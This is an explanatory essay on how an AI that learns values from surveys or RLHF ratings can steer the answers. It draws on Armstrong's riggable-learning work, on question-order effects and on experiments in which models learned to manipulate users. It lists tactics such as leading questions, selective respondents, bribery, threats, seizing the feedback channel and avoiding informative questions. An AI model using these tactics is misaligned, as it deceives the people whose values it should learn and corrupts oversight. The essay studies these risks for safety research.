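# How an AI with a stake in the result can shift a survey of human values, and how timing and framing change the answers

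## Why an AI that learns values by asking may steer the answers

In value learning, an AI system learns its goals from evidence about what people want, whereas in the older approach a programmer writes the goals in advance. Much of this evidence comes from people answering questions, rating the system's work, or choosing between two of its outputs. This creates a problem when the system does better under some answers than others, because it can often influence what people tell it.

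### Learning goals from people

Writing goals down is hard even for small jobs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The programmer needs a reward function, a rule that scores each possible course of events from what the robot's sensors register. A rough version of the rule will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Yet people who could never write the rule can usually recognise a well-scrambled egg. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) also favoured learning, because mistakes in hand-coded values could do serious harm, whereas programmers have some room to correct an agent that learns its values.

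Christiano and colleagues built a system that learns from comparisons. It starts with a policy, which is the AI's rule for choosing its next action from what has happened so far. Software cuts the resulting behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and shows them in pairs to a person, who marks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare. A second program, the reward model, then looks for scores that would explain those choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips, the model puts the chance that the person picks the first at

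P(first) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the policy is trained to achieve high predicted scores, its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare, and the process repeats. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and about an hour of their answers was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

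Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between replies and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several methods that developers apply after a model's initial training. It matters most where no answer is simply correct, as with tone, style or choosing the better of two poems.

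### Ratings as survey answers

Value elicitation means finding out what people value through questions, ratings, choices or interviews. It includes activities as different as picking the better of two replies, answering an opinion poll and talking about one's life in a long interview. In each case, somebody has to choose the respondents, the timing, the wording and the options, and then decide how to turn the answers into a result.

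Christiano and colleagues called one step of their method "preference elicitation". In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) classify RLHF as both survey research and content moderation, since it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments. They find that it falls short of the standards of survey research because developers often leave unclear which population the raters represent and whether the ratings measure what they should. The designers also instruct raters beforehand on what counts as good behaviour, which partly shapes their answers.

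Economists have already faced this problem with surveys. *AI-megeddon*, a University of Stirling blog post on survey design and AI, describes the survey that put a dollar value on the wildlife lost after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and the scrutiny of such surveys that followed. Researchers found that people's stated preferences shift with superficial changes to a question and shift too little with substantive ones.

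What an AI learns about people's values also depends on how it elicits them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the priorities people state with what they reward in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses. The relative priorities aligned with broad profiles of the responses' attributes, but their average alignment with text features the researchers designed as stand-ins was close to zero. Both kinds of evidence were informative, but about different things, so a learner given only one would form a different picture.

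### A learner that already has goals

An answer about what people value can change an agent's goals, whereas an accurate weather forecast is useful whatever those goals are. The agent still has its old goals when it decides whether to seek an answer about values.

Armstrong's central argument is that an agent that learns its values by asking can have a reason to influence the answers. Starting the agent with no goals won't help, because it would then have no reason to do anything, including learn. A capable agent's model of the world includes the people it talks to, so before it asks its programmer "Should I do action A?", it has some expectation of the answer. It can therefore foresee which goals it will hold afterwards, and it judges them by its current goals. If the likely answer would commit it to something that scores badly by its current goals, it has a reason not to ask, or to phrase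 the question in a way likely to get a different answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. He expects it to be worse when an agent learns while operating, because its current goals then govern everything it does during the learning.

The blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a simpler example of the same problem, in which a coin toss decides which goal the AI will pursue. The AI can look at how the coin landed, or it can turn the coin to heads and then look. Either way, it ends up certain of its goal and can point to an observation that supports it, so distinguishing learning from manipulation requires a formal condition on how the AI's actions affect the expected result.

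People with a stake in a survey can steer it too. Suppose a contractor renovates a kitchen, writes the customer's satisfaction form, and gets a bonus if the score is high enough. She can ask how the customer likes the finished kitchen and leave out the three weeks of delay. She can hand over the form on the afternoon the new worktop goes in, before any leaks have had time to appear, and give it to whichever member of the household chose the tiles. Neither of them lies. Now suppose she also uses the form to decide what this customer wants from the next job. The answers that earned her the bonus become her standard of good work, and she may deliver another attractive kitchen late because the form didn't ask about the delay.

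Armstrong lists the means by which a sufficiently advanced agent, learning through questions and answers, could do the same:

- putting certain questions to certain people
- timing questions for when respondents are especially tired, or especially alert
- using ambiguous language, or terms that the agent and the respondent understand differently
- asking leading questions
- choosing hypothetical cases that bring the responses it wants
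- bribing or threatening a respondent
- taking over the communication channel and feeding itself the answers

Armstrong illustrates the hypothetical cases with the trolley problem, a pair of stories from moral philosophy. In one, a person pulls a lever to divert a train, which then kills someone. In the other, a person pushes someone in front of the train. The situations are formally quite similar, but people tend to react to them differently. If programmers expect the agent to generalise from simple examples, it can present whichever story generalises in its favour, and respondents would still be answering truthfully about the case they were shown.

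Anyone who noticed bribery, threats or a seized channel would recognize misconduct. The other means are harder to spot, because every survey has to choose whom to ask, when to ask them and how to word the questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, treats choosing comparisons and annotators as a normal problem of experimental design, with the aim of learning as much as possible about the reward model on a limited budget. The system that Christiano and colleagues built also chose its own questions, by training several reward models and asking about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. So a record showing that an AI picked the questions and respondents isn't by itself evidence of manipulation, and one would also have to know what the AI was trying to achieve by picking them.

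Armstrong's list is a forecast, based on reasoning, of what capable agents would do. He reports no experiment in which an agent did these things, and he does not indicate how much each one would change a result.

### Error, frames and steering

People give inconsistent answers for several reasons, and only some of them are of any use to an agent with a stake in the result. It helps to write a single answer as a sum:

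answer = view + shift due to the frame + random error

(The first term is a convenience. Whether people always have a settled view for a survey to find is a hard question, and their behaviour alone can't settle it.)

Random errors occur when raters select the wrong option by accident, misread an option or stop paying attention. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer reply A, and 10 of the 100 answers are random. On average, A then gets 59 votes, 54 from people who chose it deliberately and 5 from people who answered at random. The error slightly reduces A's majority but doesn't reverse it, and the estimate becomes more stable with more respondents.

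A frame is any feature of how someone asks a question (wording, order, options, setting) that changes the answers without changing what the question is about. In the standard example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply research on framing to AI training in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that some raters give non-attitudes, which are answers from people who hold no opinion on the matter, and that others give constructed preferences, which they form while answering from whatever the question brings to mind.

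In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Had those raters merely scattered around the same average as everyone else, dropping them would have left the average roughly where it was. (They may also have held different views, so the figure is not a clean measure of framing.)

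Unlike a dataset, an experiment can hold the underlying goal fixed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short drives in a game with fixed rewards: minus one point for each move, plus one for a coin, and plus fifty for reaching the goal. The researchers then showed participants extra calculations, trained them to judge in a certain way, or changed only the question. All three interventions moved the expressed preferences towards a pattern that the researchers had picked in advance, though changing the question had a significant effect only in some settings. Their purpose was helpful, as they wanted answers that the learning algorithm would interpret correctly.

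If everyone reads the same slanted question, surveying more people makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Frame effects like these occur even in surveys that nobody means to bias. An interested agent is one that can affect the survey and does better under some results than others. It steers the survey when it chooses the conditions because of the result they will produce. In terms of the sum above, it chooses a frame for the shift that frame adds. Random error is little use to the agent because it can't predict which way a slip will go, but it can use a known frame effect to move answers in the direction it wants.

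An AI can steer people's answers just by optimising a score that those answers affect, without malice or any representation of what manipulation is. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) shows the mechanism in a simulated video recommender. Each simulated user has five preferences and five weaknesses for tricks such as cliffhangers, and the recommender earns a point whenever the user watches a video to the end. A recommender that knows both the preferences and the weaknesses selects the video with the highest predicted chance of being finished. Its users finish about 77% of the time, against 46% for a recommender that always picks the video the user would like best. On a scale where zero stands for doing something else with the time, the first leaves users at about −2.4 and the second at about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the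 formulas, so the sizes are only illustrative. They also warn that an AI learning people's values will inevitably pick up information about their irrationalities.

Experiments with language models also support this concern. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative tactics, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. Feedback can also reinforce a bias when raters aren't gullible. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built models whose better replies also carried a bias. Ratings of quality amplified the bias even though the raters did not favor it.

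Anyone running or judging such a survey first tests whether the learner gains by steering the answers, then decides which answers count when they change with the framing. The next steps are the practical choices of wording, timing, respondents and interviewer, in that order. The last step is to remove the learner's reason to steer.

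## Testing whether the learner gains by steering the answers

Before writing any questions, a survey's designers can check whether the learner would gain by steering the answers. They list what the learner could do during the survey (ask or stay silent, use one wording or another, choose some respondents over others) and work out the learner's expected final belief for each option. If that expected belief depends on what the learner does, and the learner scores better under some results than others, it has a reason to steer. But the most natural version of this check passes some learners it should reject.

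### Cake or Death

Armstrong leads up to the check with an example he calls Cake or Death, after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If cake is the right value, each cake scores one point and deaths score nothing; if death is the right value, the scoring is reversed. The agent can also ask which value is right before acting, and the answer will remove all its uncertainty about its values.

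If the AI doesn't ask, a cake has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths have an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it kills three people.

If it does ask, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one, and half the time it will hear "death" and kill three. A naive agent scores both futures by the values it holds now, which are still evenly split:

asking = 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1

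Since 1 is less than 1.5, the naive agent never asks. It judges its later conduct by values it will no longer hold. Armstrong warns that this mistake, though it looks obvious here, is easy to make without noticing. The designer makes a small change in a formula, using the probability that a value is correct given the evidence so far instead of the probability that it is correct in the world where the agent ends up. With the second probability, a cake counts in full in the world where the answer is "cake", and so do the deaths in the other world. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

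The repaired agent can still go wrong, in what Armstrong calls the sophisticated version of the problem. Suppose it works out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, it kills three people, and it expects a score of 1.5. So it avoids the question. It already knows the answer, but it is designed to change its values only when it hears it. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability.

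If the quantities are reversed, so that the agent can make three cakes or one death, asking is worth 3 and not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent would therefore give up to 1.5 points to get somebody to say "cake". Armstrong adds that what it gives up could include things very painful for people.

An organisation can be in the same position. A company's rules might require it to drop a feature only if users reject it in a survey. If the helpline staff have been hearing complaints for months, the managers know how the survey would come out, and they can keep the feature as long as nobody runs the survey.

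### No action may move the expected answer

Ordinary beliefs about facts don't allow this trick. Suppose someone is about to make an observation that will come out as o or not-o, and it bears on some hypothesis h. The average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their present belief:

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h)

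Somebody who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today. This is known as conservation of expected evidence, and Armstrong carries it over to values under the name "conservation of expected ethics". For every value u and every action a open to the agent,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct)

where E stands for the expected, or average, later probability. The condition still lets the agent learn a great deal. An agent that doesn't know what it will hear goes from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 when it asks, and the average of those is 0.5. *Learning and manipulating learning* puts this in terms of variance, a measure of remaining uncertainty. In its coin example, looking cuts the variance from 1/4 to zero and leaves the expectation alone, whereas turning the coin moves the expectation. The sophisticated Cake or Death agent breaks the condition, since asking will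 certainly take it from 0.5 to 1.

Armstrong then shows that the condition isn't strong enough. This time the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it doesn't yet know which is easy. It will find out before it has to act. Without asking about values, it will make three of whichever is easy and expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But suppose it expects a reliable source to answer its question with "the moral value is the hard one". After hearing that, it will make one of the hard thing and score 1. So it would rather not ask. (If it expected to hear that the moral value was the easy one, it would expect 3 and be desperate to ask.)

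The expected probabilities don't reveal this. The set-up treats cake and death exactly alike, so the expected probability that cake is correct stays at 0.5 whether or not the agent asks. What does change is the probability of each value once the agent knows which option is easy. If cake is easy, asking takes the probability that cake is correct to 0, and if cake is hard, asking takes it to 1. The condition therefore has to hold for an agent that knows any given fact h:

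E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

An agent that meets this stronger condition can't gain by staying ignorant. If death turns out to be easy, the agent gives death a probability of zero whether or not it asked, so it will make the hard thing anyway.

The same gap can appear in a survey. Suppose an AI must find out whether each of a hundred towns would prefer a park or a library, then build what the town prefers. Parks are cheaper in fifty towns and libraries in the other fifty, and the AI starts by giving each town a 0.5 probability of wanting a park. It words its questions to favour the cheaper option, so its expected final probability that a town wants a park is 0.7 where parks are cheaper and 0.3 where libraries are. The average across all hundred towns is still 0.5. An auditor who checks only that average will find nothing wrong, but separating the towns by which option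 is cheaper reveals a shift of 0.2 towards that option in each group. The first facts to check are therefore those that change what the learner would gain.

Nobody can check every fact, and Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design an agent that satisfies his condition. He also says the condition may be too strong to be useful unless designers limit the facts it covers. A designer may also want an agent that actively seeks out its values, at least early on, but any such eagerness upsets the balance. For example, the agent might avoid someone it expects to contradict what earlier people told it, because that conversation would undo some of its learning.

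### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Five years later, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) generalized the check in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their agent learns its reward function while acting on it. It alternates between acting and observing until the interaction ends, and the complete record of actions and observations is its history. A learning process is a rule that turns each complete history into probabilities over reward functions. This definition is broad enough to cover even an AI that writes down its own reward function and then reads it.

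To state the condition, take the average of the possible reward functions after a given history, weighted by their probabilities, and call it e(history). The process is unriggable if the sum

Σ P(history | policy) × e(history)

over all complete histories comes out the same for every policy the agent could follow, starting from any point in the interaction. If some policy changes the sum, the process is riggable. An unriggable process is one where the agent can't change, on average, the reward function it expects to learn.

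A process is uninfluenceable when it meets a stricter requirement, which concerns where the reward function comes from. There must be some rule that links each possible environment to reward functions, so that the agent's only uncertainty is about which environment it is in:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

Here the sum runs over all possible environments. The agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in, but they don't determine which reward function goes with that environment.

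Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is easier and brings 10 points under the banker's reward function, while success as a doctor brings 1 point under the doctor's. The child follows the same learning rule in each version of the example, and only its beliefs about the parents change.

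| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of learning "banker" from the mother | Chance of learning "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

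When the parents agree, there is a fact to discover, and the child can learn it by asking either one. If they disagree and the child knows what each thinks, it chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask.

The middle case is less obvious because the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks, but it still isn't uninfluenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so the rule would have to link this world to banking. Asking the father and hearing "doctor" would likewise require the rule to link the same world to medicine. No rule can do both, so the result depends partly on the parents and partly on which one the child chooses to ask.

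*Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post, describes uninfluenceable as roughly "unriggable in all background info about the universe", which connects it to Armstrong's stronger condition. The child in the middle case passes the check only because it doesn't know which world it is in. Once it learns that its mother favours banking and its father medicine, the same learning rule becomes riggable. Likewise, a learner that doesn't know how men and women differ on a survey question can't favour either answer by choosing whom to ask, but it can once a pilot study reveals the difference, even though its design hasn't changed. So whoever runs the survey has to repeat the check whenever the learner finds out more about its respondents.

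### Reversing the result without moving the average

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how an agent can exploit an unriggable process. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads, it plays white and scores a point if white wins. On tails, it plays black and scores a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without changing which side it plays. Whether or not it swaps, it has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white, so the process is unriggable. Yet the agent should swap, because it will then score by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

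For an agent that knows the coin came up heads, swapping changes the probability of the reward function that favours white from 1 to 0, so the stronger check detects the swap, which the weaker one missed. The survey equivalent would be to reverse the coding of a rating scale. A learner that thinks support and opposition are equally likely can do this without changing its expected result. It would then give people the opposite of what they asked for, and would gain if the opposite is easier to provide.

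The agent may also choose whichever source answers soonest. In Armstrong's 2018 blog post *Reward function learning*, a robot must find out whether to cook or wash by asking either an adult or an infant who answers at random. It updates on the first answer it gets. Both people are equally likely to give either answer, so the process is unriggable, and the robot asks the infant because the adult is further away.

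Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has a matching uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. Each observation has the same probability under both processes, and the average reward function after each history is also the same, so an agent should behave identically under both.

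*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this by comparing the story of the parents with a second story, about a ghost, that has only two possible worlds, one for "banker" and one for "doctor". The child's possible histories have the same probabilities in both stories. A child that can ask only one parent one question therefore can't tell which story it is in, because it never learns what the other parent would have said.

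For someone judging a survey, the equivalence theorem is no substitute for checking what the learner would do if it knew particular facts. To match the middle case of the parents, Armstrong and colleagues give one construction in which the world where both parents say "banker" gets one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. The world where they disagree gets half of each. If the mother says "banker", both worlds are equally likely, and their reward functions average to the banker's. But the first of these penalises success in medicine, which nobody would have chosen as a way to reward a career in banking. *Learning and manipulating learning* notes that the set of environments may also have to include "impossible" ones. And the equivalence leaves behaviour unchanged, so the chess player's counterpart would still lose on purpose.

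### What a riggable learner will give up

A riggable learner can do something worse than pick a convenient goal. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If asking the mother now carries a one-point penalty, whichever career turns out to be right, asking the father is better under both reward functions. It gives 10 points rather than 9 under the banker function, and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function.

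The child still asks the mother. That makes it a banker, so its result is scored with the banker's reward function and it gets 9. Asking the father would make it a doctor with a score of 1. The child accepts a lower score under every reward function it might learn because asking the mother also determines which reward function is used.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent acting optimally under an unriggable learning process never sacrifices points with certainty. For any riggable process, they prove that some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent's best policy do so. A relabelling keeps the structure of the learning process but changes which reward functions its verdicts stand for. A particular riggable learner may therefore behave sensibly in its actual task, and the theorem doesn't predict how often real ones would misbehave. But a riggable learning process doesn't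 guarantee good behaviour by itself, because that also depends on the reward functions involved.

*Reward function learning* describes a robot that can set its own task by pushing a lever to "cook" or "wash". Its best plan is to cook two pizzas, then travel to the lever and push it to "cook". The trip earns nothing, and another plan would have scored more whether judged on cooking or on washing, but the trip makes the pizzas count. A council would be doing much the same if it built a bypass and then surveyed residents until it had evidence that they wanted one.

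The learner can also give the respondent the answer. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that manages an internet forum and earns a reward for letting authorised users, whom it recognises by a password, into a private section. There is no problem if the bot can only wait for passwords or ask for them. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a bot that can talk to users has a reason to give them the password while nominally asking for it. A leading question has a similar but weaker effect, because it supplies part of the answer that the learner later counts as evidence.

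Careful procedures can be riggable too. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. It could ask a guard at random and accept the answer, or it could investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful and only then ask that one. Only the second plan is riggable, although it sounds better. Suppose the AI is 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It can stop investigating before it reaches 99%, so that it never has to ask him and commit to cake. A sufficiently powerful AI could also use the delay to take control of the guard.

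Asking a guard at random is a proper learning process because the AI learns a definite fact, which is what that guard says, though this may well be the wrong fact to learn. The post treats these as separate questions, and we have to settle whether the AI is learning about anything before we can ask whether it is learning about the right thing.

### Two wordings of one question

This example, with invented numbers, applies the check to the wording of a survey. An AI is trying to learn whether people favour a policy, and it starts with a probability of 0.5 that they do. It will get one yes-or-no answer. With a neutral wording, the chance of a "yes" is 0.8 if people favour the policy and 0.2 if they don't. With a leading wording, those chances are 0.95 and 0.7.

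A face-value learner treats an answer as equally good evidence however the question was put. It believes 0.8 after any "yes" and 0.2 after any "no". Under the neutral wording, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so its expected belief is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as its starting point. Under the leading wording, the chance of a "yes" rises to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.825, and the expected belief becomes

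0.825 × 0.8 + 0.175 × 0.2 = 0.695

The wording moved the expected belief by 0.195, even though what people want did not change. If the AI earned 100 points multiplied by its final belief, the leading question would raise its expected score by 19.5 points.

Now take a learner that knows what the leading wording does. After a "yes" it believes 0.475 / 0.825, or about 0.576, because it realises that many people would have said yes anyway. After a "no" it believes 0.025 / 0.175, or about 0.143, because a "no" to a question that invites a "yes" is strong evidence. The average works out as it should:

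0.825 × 0.576 + 0.175 × 0.143 = 0.5

| | Neutral wording | Leading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 0.5 | 0.825 |
| Face-value learner: belief after "yes" / "no" | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| Face-value learner: expected belief | 0.5 | 0.695 |
| Informed learner: belief after "yes" / "no" | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.576 / 0.143 |
| Informed learner: expected belief | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The informed learner gains nothing on average from the leading question and has a reason to avoid it. After hearing the answer, its guess about whether people favour the policy would be right 80% of the time with the neutral wording and 62.5% of the time with the leading one.

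More respondents would make the two learners diverge further. Suppose the AI puts the leading question to a large sample of people who mostly oppose the policy, and 70% say yes. The face-value learner expects about 80% to say yes if people favour the policy and about 20% if they don't. Since 70% is much closer to 80%, it becomes nearly certain that people favour the policy. The informed learner expects 95% if they favour it and 70% if they don't, so it correctly concludes that they oppose it.

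All of this assumes the informed learner has the correct figures for the wording's effect. For real questions, somebody has to measure them in experiments. If people who don't favour the policy were more likely to say "yes" than the learner supposes, part of the shift would reappear.

Keeping the average belief fixed is also not enough if the AI gains when its belief passes a threshold. Suppose a council adopts a policy whenever the AI's final belief is above 0.55, and the AI gains from adoption. With the neutral question, the AI passes the threshold half the time, with a belief of 0.8. With the leading question, it passes 82.5% of the time, with a belief of 0.576. The belief is accurate in both cases and still averages 0.5, but the AI has chosen the leading question because its weaker evidence is enough to get the policy adopted. So the check has to cover how other people will use the result,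 as well as the AI's own beliefs.

### Limits of a pass

A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still be useless or harmful. *Reward function learning* gives examples: a process that never learns anything, one that finds out what the adult wants and does the opposite, and one that asks the infant when the infant is the only source that counts. The check tests only for steering, so the designer still has to make sure the survey asks the right people about the right thing.

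A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a more troubling case, in which an AI is certain from the start that its reward function is the amount its human teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does can change that reward function, so the process passes the check. But the AI has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile by any means, including drugs. The commenter concludes that the mathematical property doesn't provide the protection its name suggests, and thinks further conditions should separate the teacher's state of mind from what the AI is trying to maximise. The objection correctly identifies a limit of the check, since a survey can be free of steering and still leave the AI with a goal that is best served by manipulating people afterwards.

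The systems people want to build may also be unable to pass this test. *Reward function learning* warns that any process involving human feedback is generally riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent". Designers can repair a riggable process or make an agent indifferent to the result, but those methods belong to the last step of the work. Until then, the 2018 post suggests that a little rigging may be acceptable in exchange for other good qualities, and that people should try to measure it, as the 0.195 in the wording example does, and control it.

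### Learners that seek only information

This testing may be unnecessary if the AI asks questions only to find things out. A reader made a similar argument in the comments under *Reward function learning*, and Armstrong disagreed.

The reader proposed separating learning about values from acting in the world. One part of the system would predict how much people value different states of the world, using only examples that people have labelled. It would request labels where the value of information was highest, meaning where an answer would most improve its decisions. The reader thought manipulation would become a big problem only if the agent modelled how its actions affect the feedback it is likely to get, and that a designer could prevent this. The reader compared the agent to Netflix, which can't base recommendations on someone's Blockbuster rentals unless it has that data.

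Armstrong replied that asking someone about their preferences informs the AI, but may also teach the person about their own preferences and lead them to form new ones. He thought that these effects can't be cleanly separated, and that forming new preferences is essential because existing ones are so messy and incomplete. But this also makes manipulation possible, and he saw no clear line between manipulating people and helping them sort out what they want. He imagined a series of questions that would probably end with the conclusion that a person wants a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure. An AI that looks for answers with high information value would have a reason to find that series.

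The reader had a good answer to this. If the AI can predict where the questions will lead, the answers carry little information, and it should already have changed its mind, because a learner that obeys conservation of expected evidence can never expect a series of questions to change its view on average. If the AI seriously doubts whether people want lobotomies, it ought to ask. If it is wrongly confident that they do, the design has already failed, and the real task is to prevent confident mistakes.

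Armstrong answered that this was precisely his definition of unriggable. He said the problem arises when a designer programs "ask a human" as an endorsement of a course of action rather than as a way to fill a real gap in the AI's knowledge.

The two agree that a learner with this property wouldn't expect to gain by pushing answers in one direction, but they disagree about whether it is easy to build one. The two wordings help show why. The informed learner supports the reader's case, since it gets better information from the neutral question and has no reason to use the leading one. But the reader also proposed an AI that doesn't anticipate the manipulative effects of its questions, which is a face-value learner. It has no incentive to choose the leading question, because it treats the two questions as equivalent, but if something else leads it to ask the leading question, it will take the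 answers at face value. Training could do this by rewarding manipulative tactics, as in Williams and Carroll's experiments. A system is dangerous when the part that chooses questions has learned which manipulative tactics work, while the part that interprets answers still takes them at face value. Separating the two parts, as the reader suggests, helps only if the part that chooses questions can't learn this without the part that interprets answers learning it too.

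An information-seeking learner can also be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. If people haven't made up their minds, the AI can remove its uncertainty by asking a question that prompts them to settle on either answer with equal probability, but the answer will be no better than the infant's. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is pessimistic about finding a definition that would keep a future AI from manipulating people's desires when it talks to them, and guesses that concepts of this kind have no precise form that would help.

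Whether a survey can be uninfluenceable depends on whether people's values exist before anyone asks about them. A comment under *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an optimist who takes it for granted that the result should depend only on how things stood at the start. Another commenter thinks that many narrow preferences, such as wanting to have a nice time now or to stay in control of one's AI systems, exist at the start, but that preferences about the long-term future mostly don't and form only when people reflect. Someone replies that such values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care what the reflection produced.

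The AI can in principle discover the narrow preferences, which don't depend on its questions. But when people form a preference while answering, the only facts available beforehand are what they would say under different conditions, and someone other than the AI has to decide which conditions count.

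## Deciding which answer counts when answers depend on the question

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to gather news for their home countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, take both figures from the report that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950. (Armstrong uses the same case. He gives 36% and dates the survey to 1950, but his account otherwise agrees.)

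This was a split-ballot experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a survey and compare the results. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the second group liked communists more, so the order of the questions almost certainly caused the 36-point gap. The order also changed answers to the other question. By Armstrong's figures, 90% thought the Soviet Union should admit American reporters when that question came first, and 66% when it came second.

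The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. Someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters finds it hard to refuse Russia's reporters the same right, whereas someone asked about communist reporters first may think only about communists. Stark and colleagues argue that the effect occurs only when respondents accept the norm, feel differently about the two parties, and don't think of the norm until the second question brings it to mind. They tested this in several countries with a similar pair of questions about political donations by businesses and labour unions, and found order effects in the countries that met these conditions.

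When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the reporters experiment in 1980, the gap was considerably smaller. The group sizes given for their experiment in Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* imply that about 57% favoured admitting communist reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second. (The column headings in his table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow his text.) Smith also found that asking about communist reporters first lowered support for American reporters only among people who refused the communists. Of the people who refused, 22% thought Russia should admit Americans when the communist question came first, against 40% when it came second. This fits the evenhandedness explanation, though the order also affected who refused the communists.

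Either question order would be legitimate in an ordinary questionnaire, so an agent with a stake in the result could have got a minority or a large majority for admitting communist reporters in 1948 by choosing which question to ask first. The informed learner in the earlier wording example could correct for a leading question because it knew how often people who favoured the policy would say yes. Here, nobody can know that rate without first deciding who counts as favouring the reporters' admission.

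### What a changed answer could mean

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) separates questions of fact from questions of opinion. If someone reports an hourly wage, a researcher can in principle check it against the employer's records. Opinions have no such record, so researchers compare different versions of the question. This can show that the versions get different answers, but usually not which version is better. Researchers can also check whether the answers relate to answers to other questions as a theory predicts, but if they don't, the theory may be wrong.

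People may already have a settled view, which the question distorts. If so, one order gets closer to their actual view than the other, and better methods should reveal which. Ghafouri and colleagues think this account applies when raters agree on what they are judging, already have stable views about it, and get a question that draws out those views without distorting them. Many comparisons between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions.

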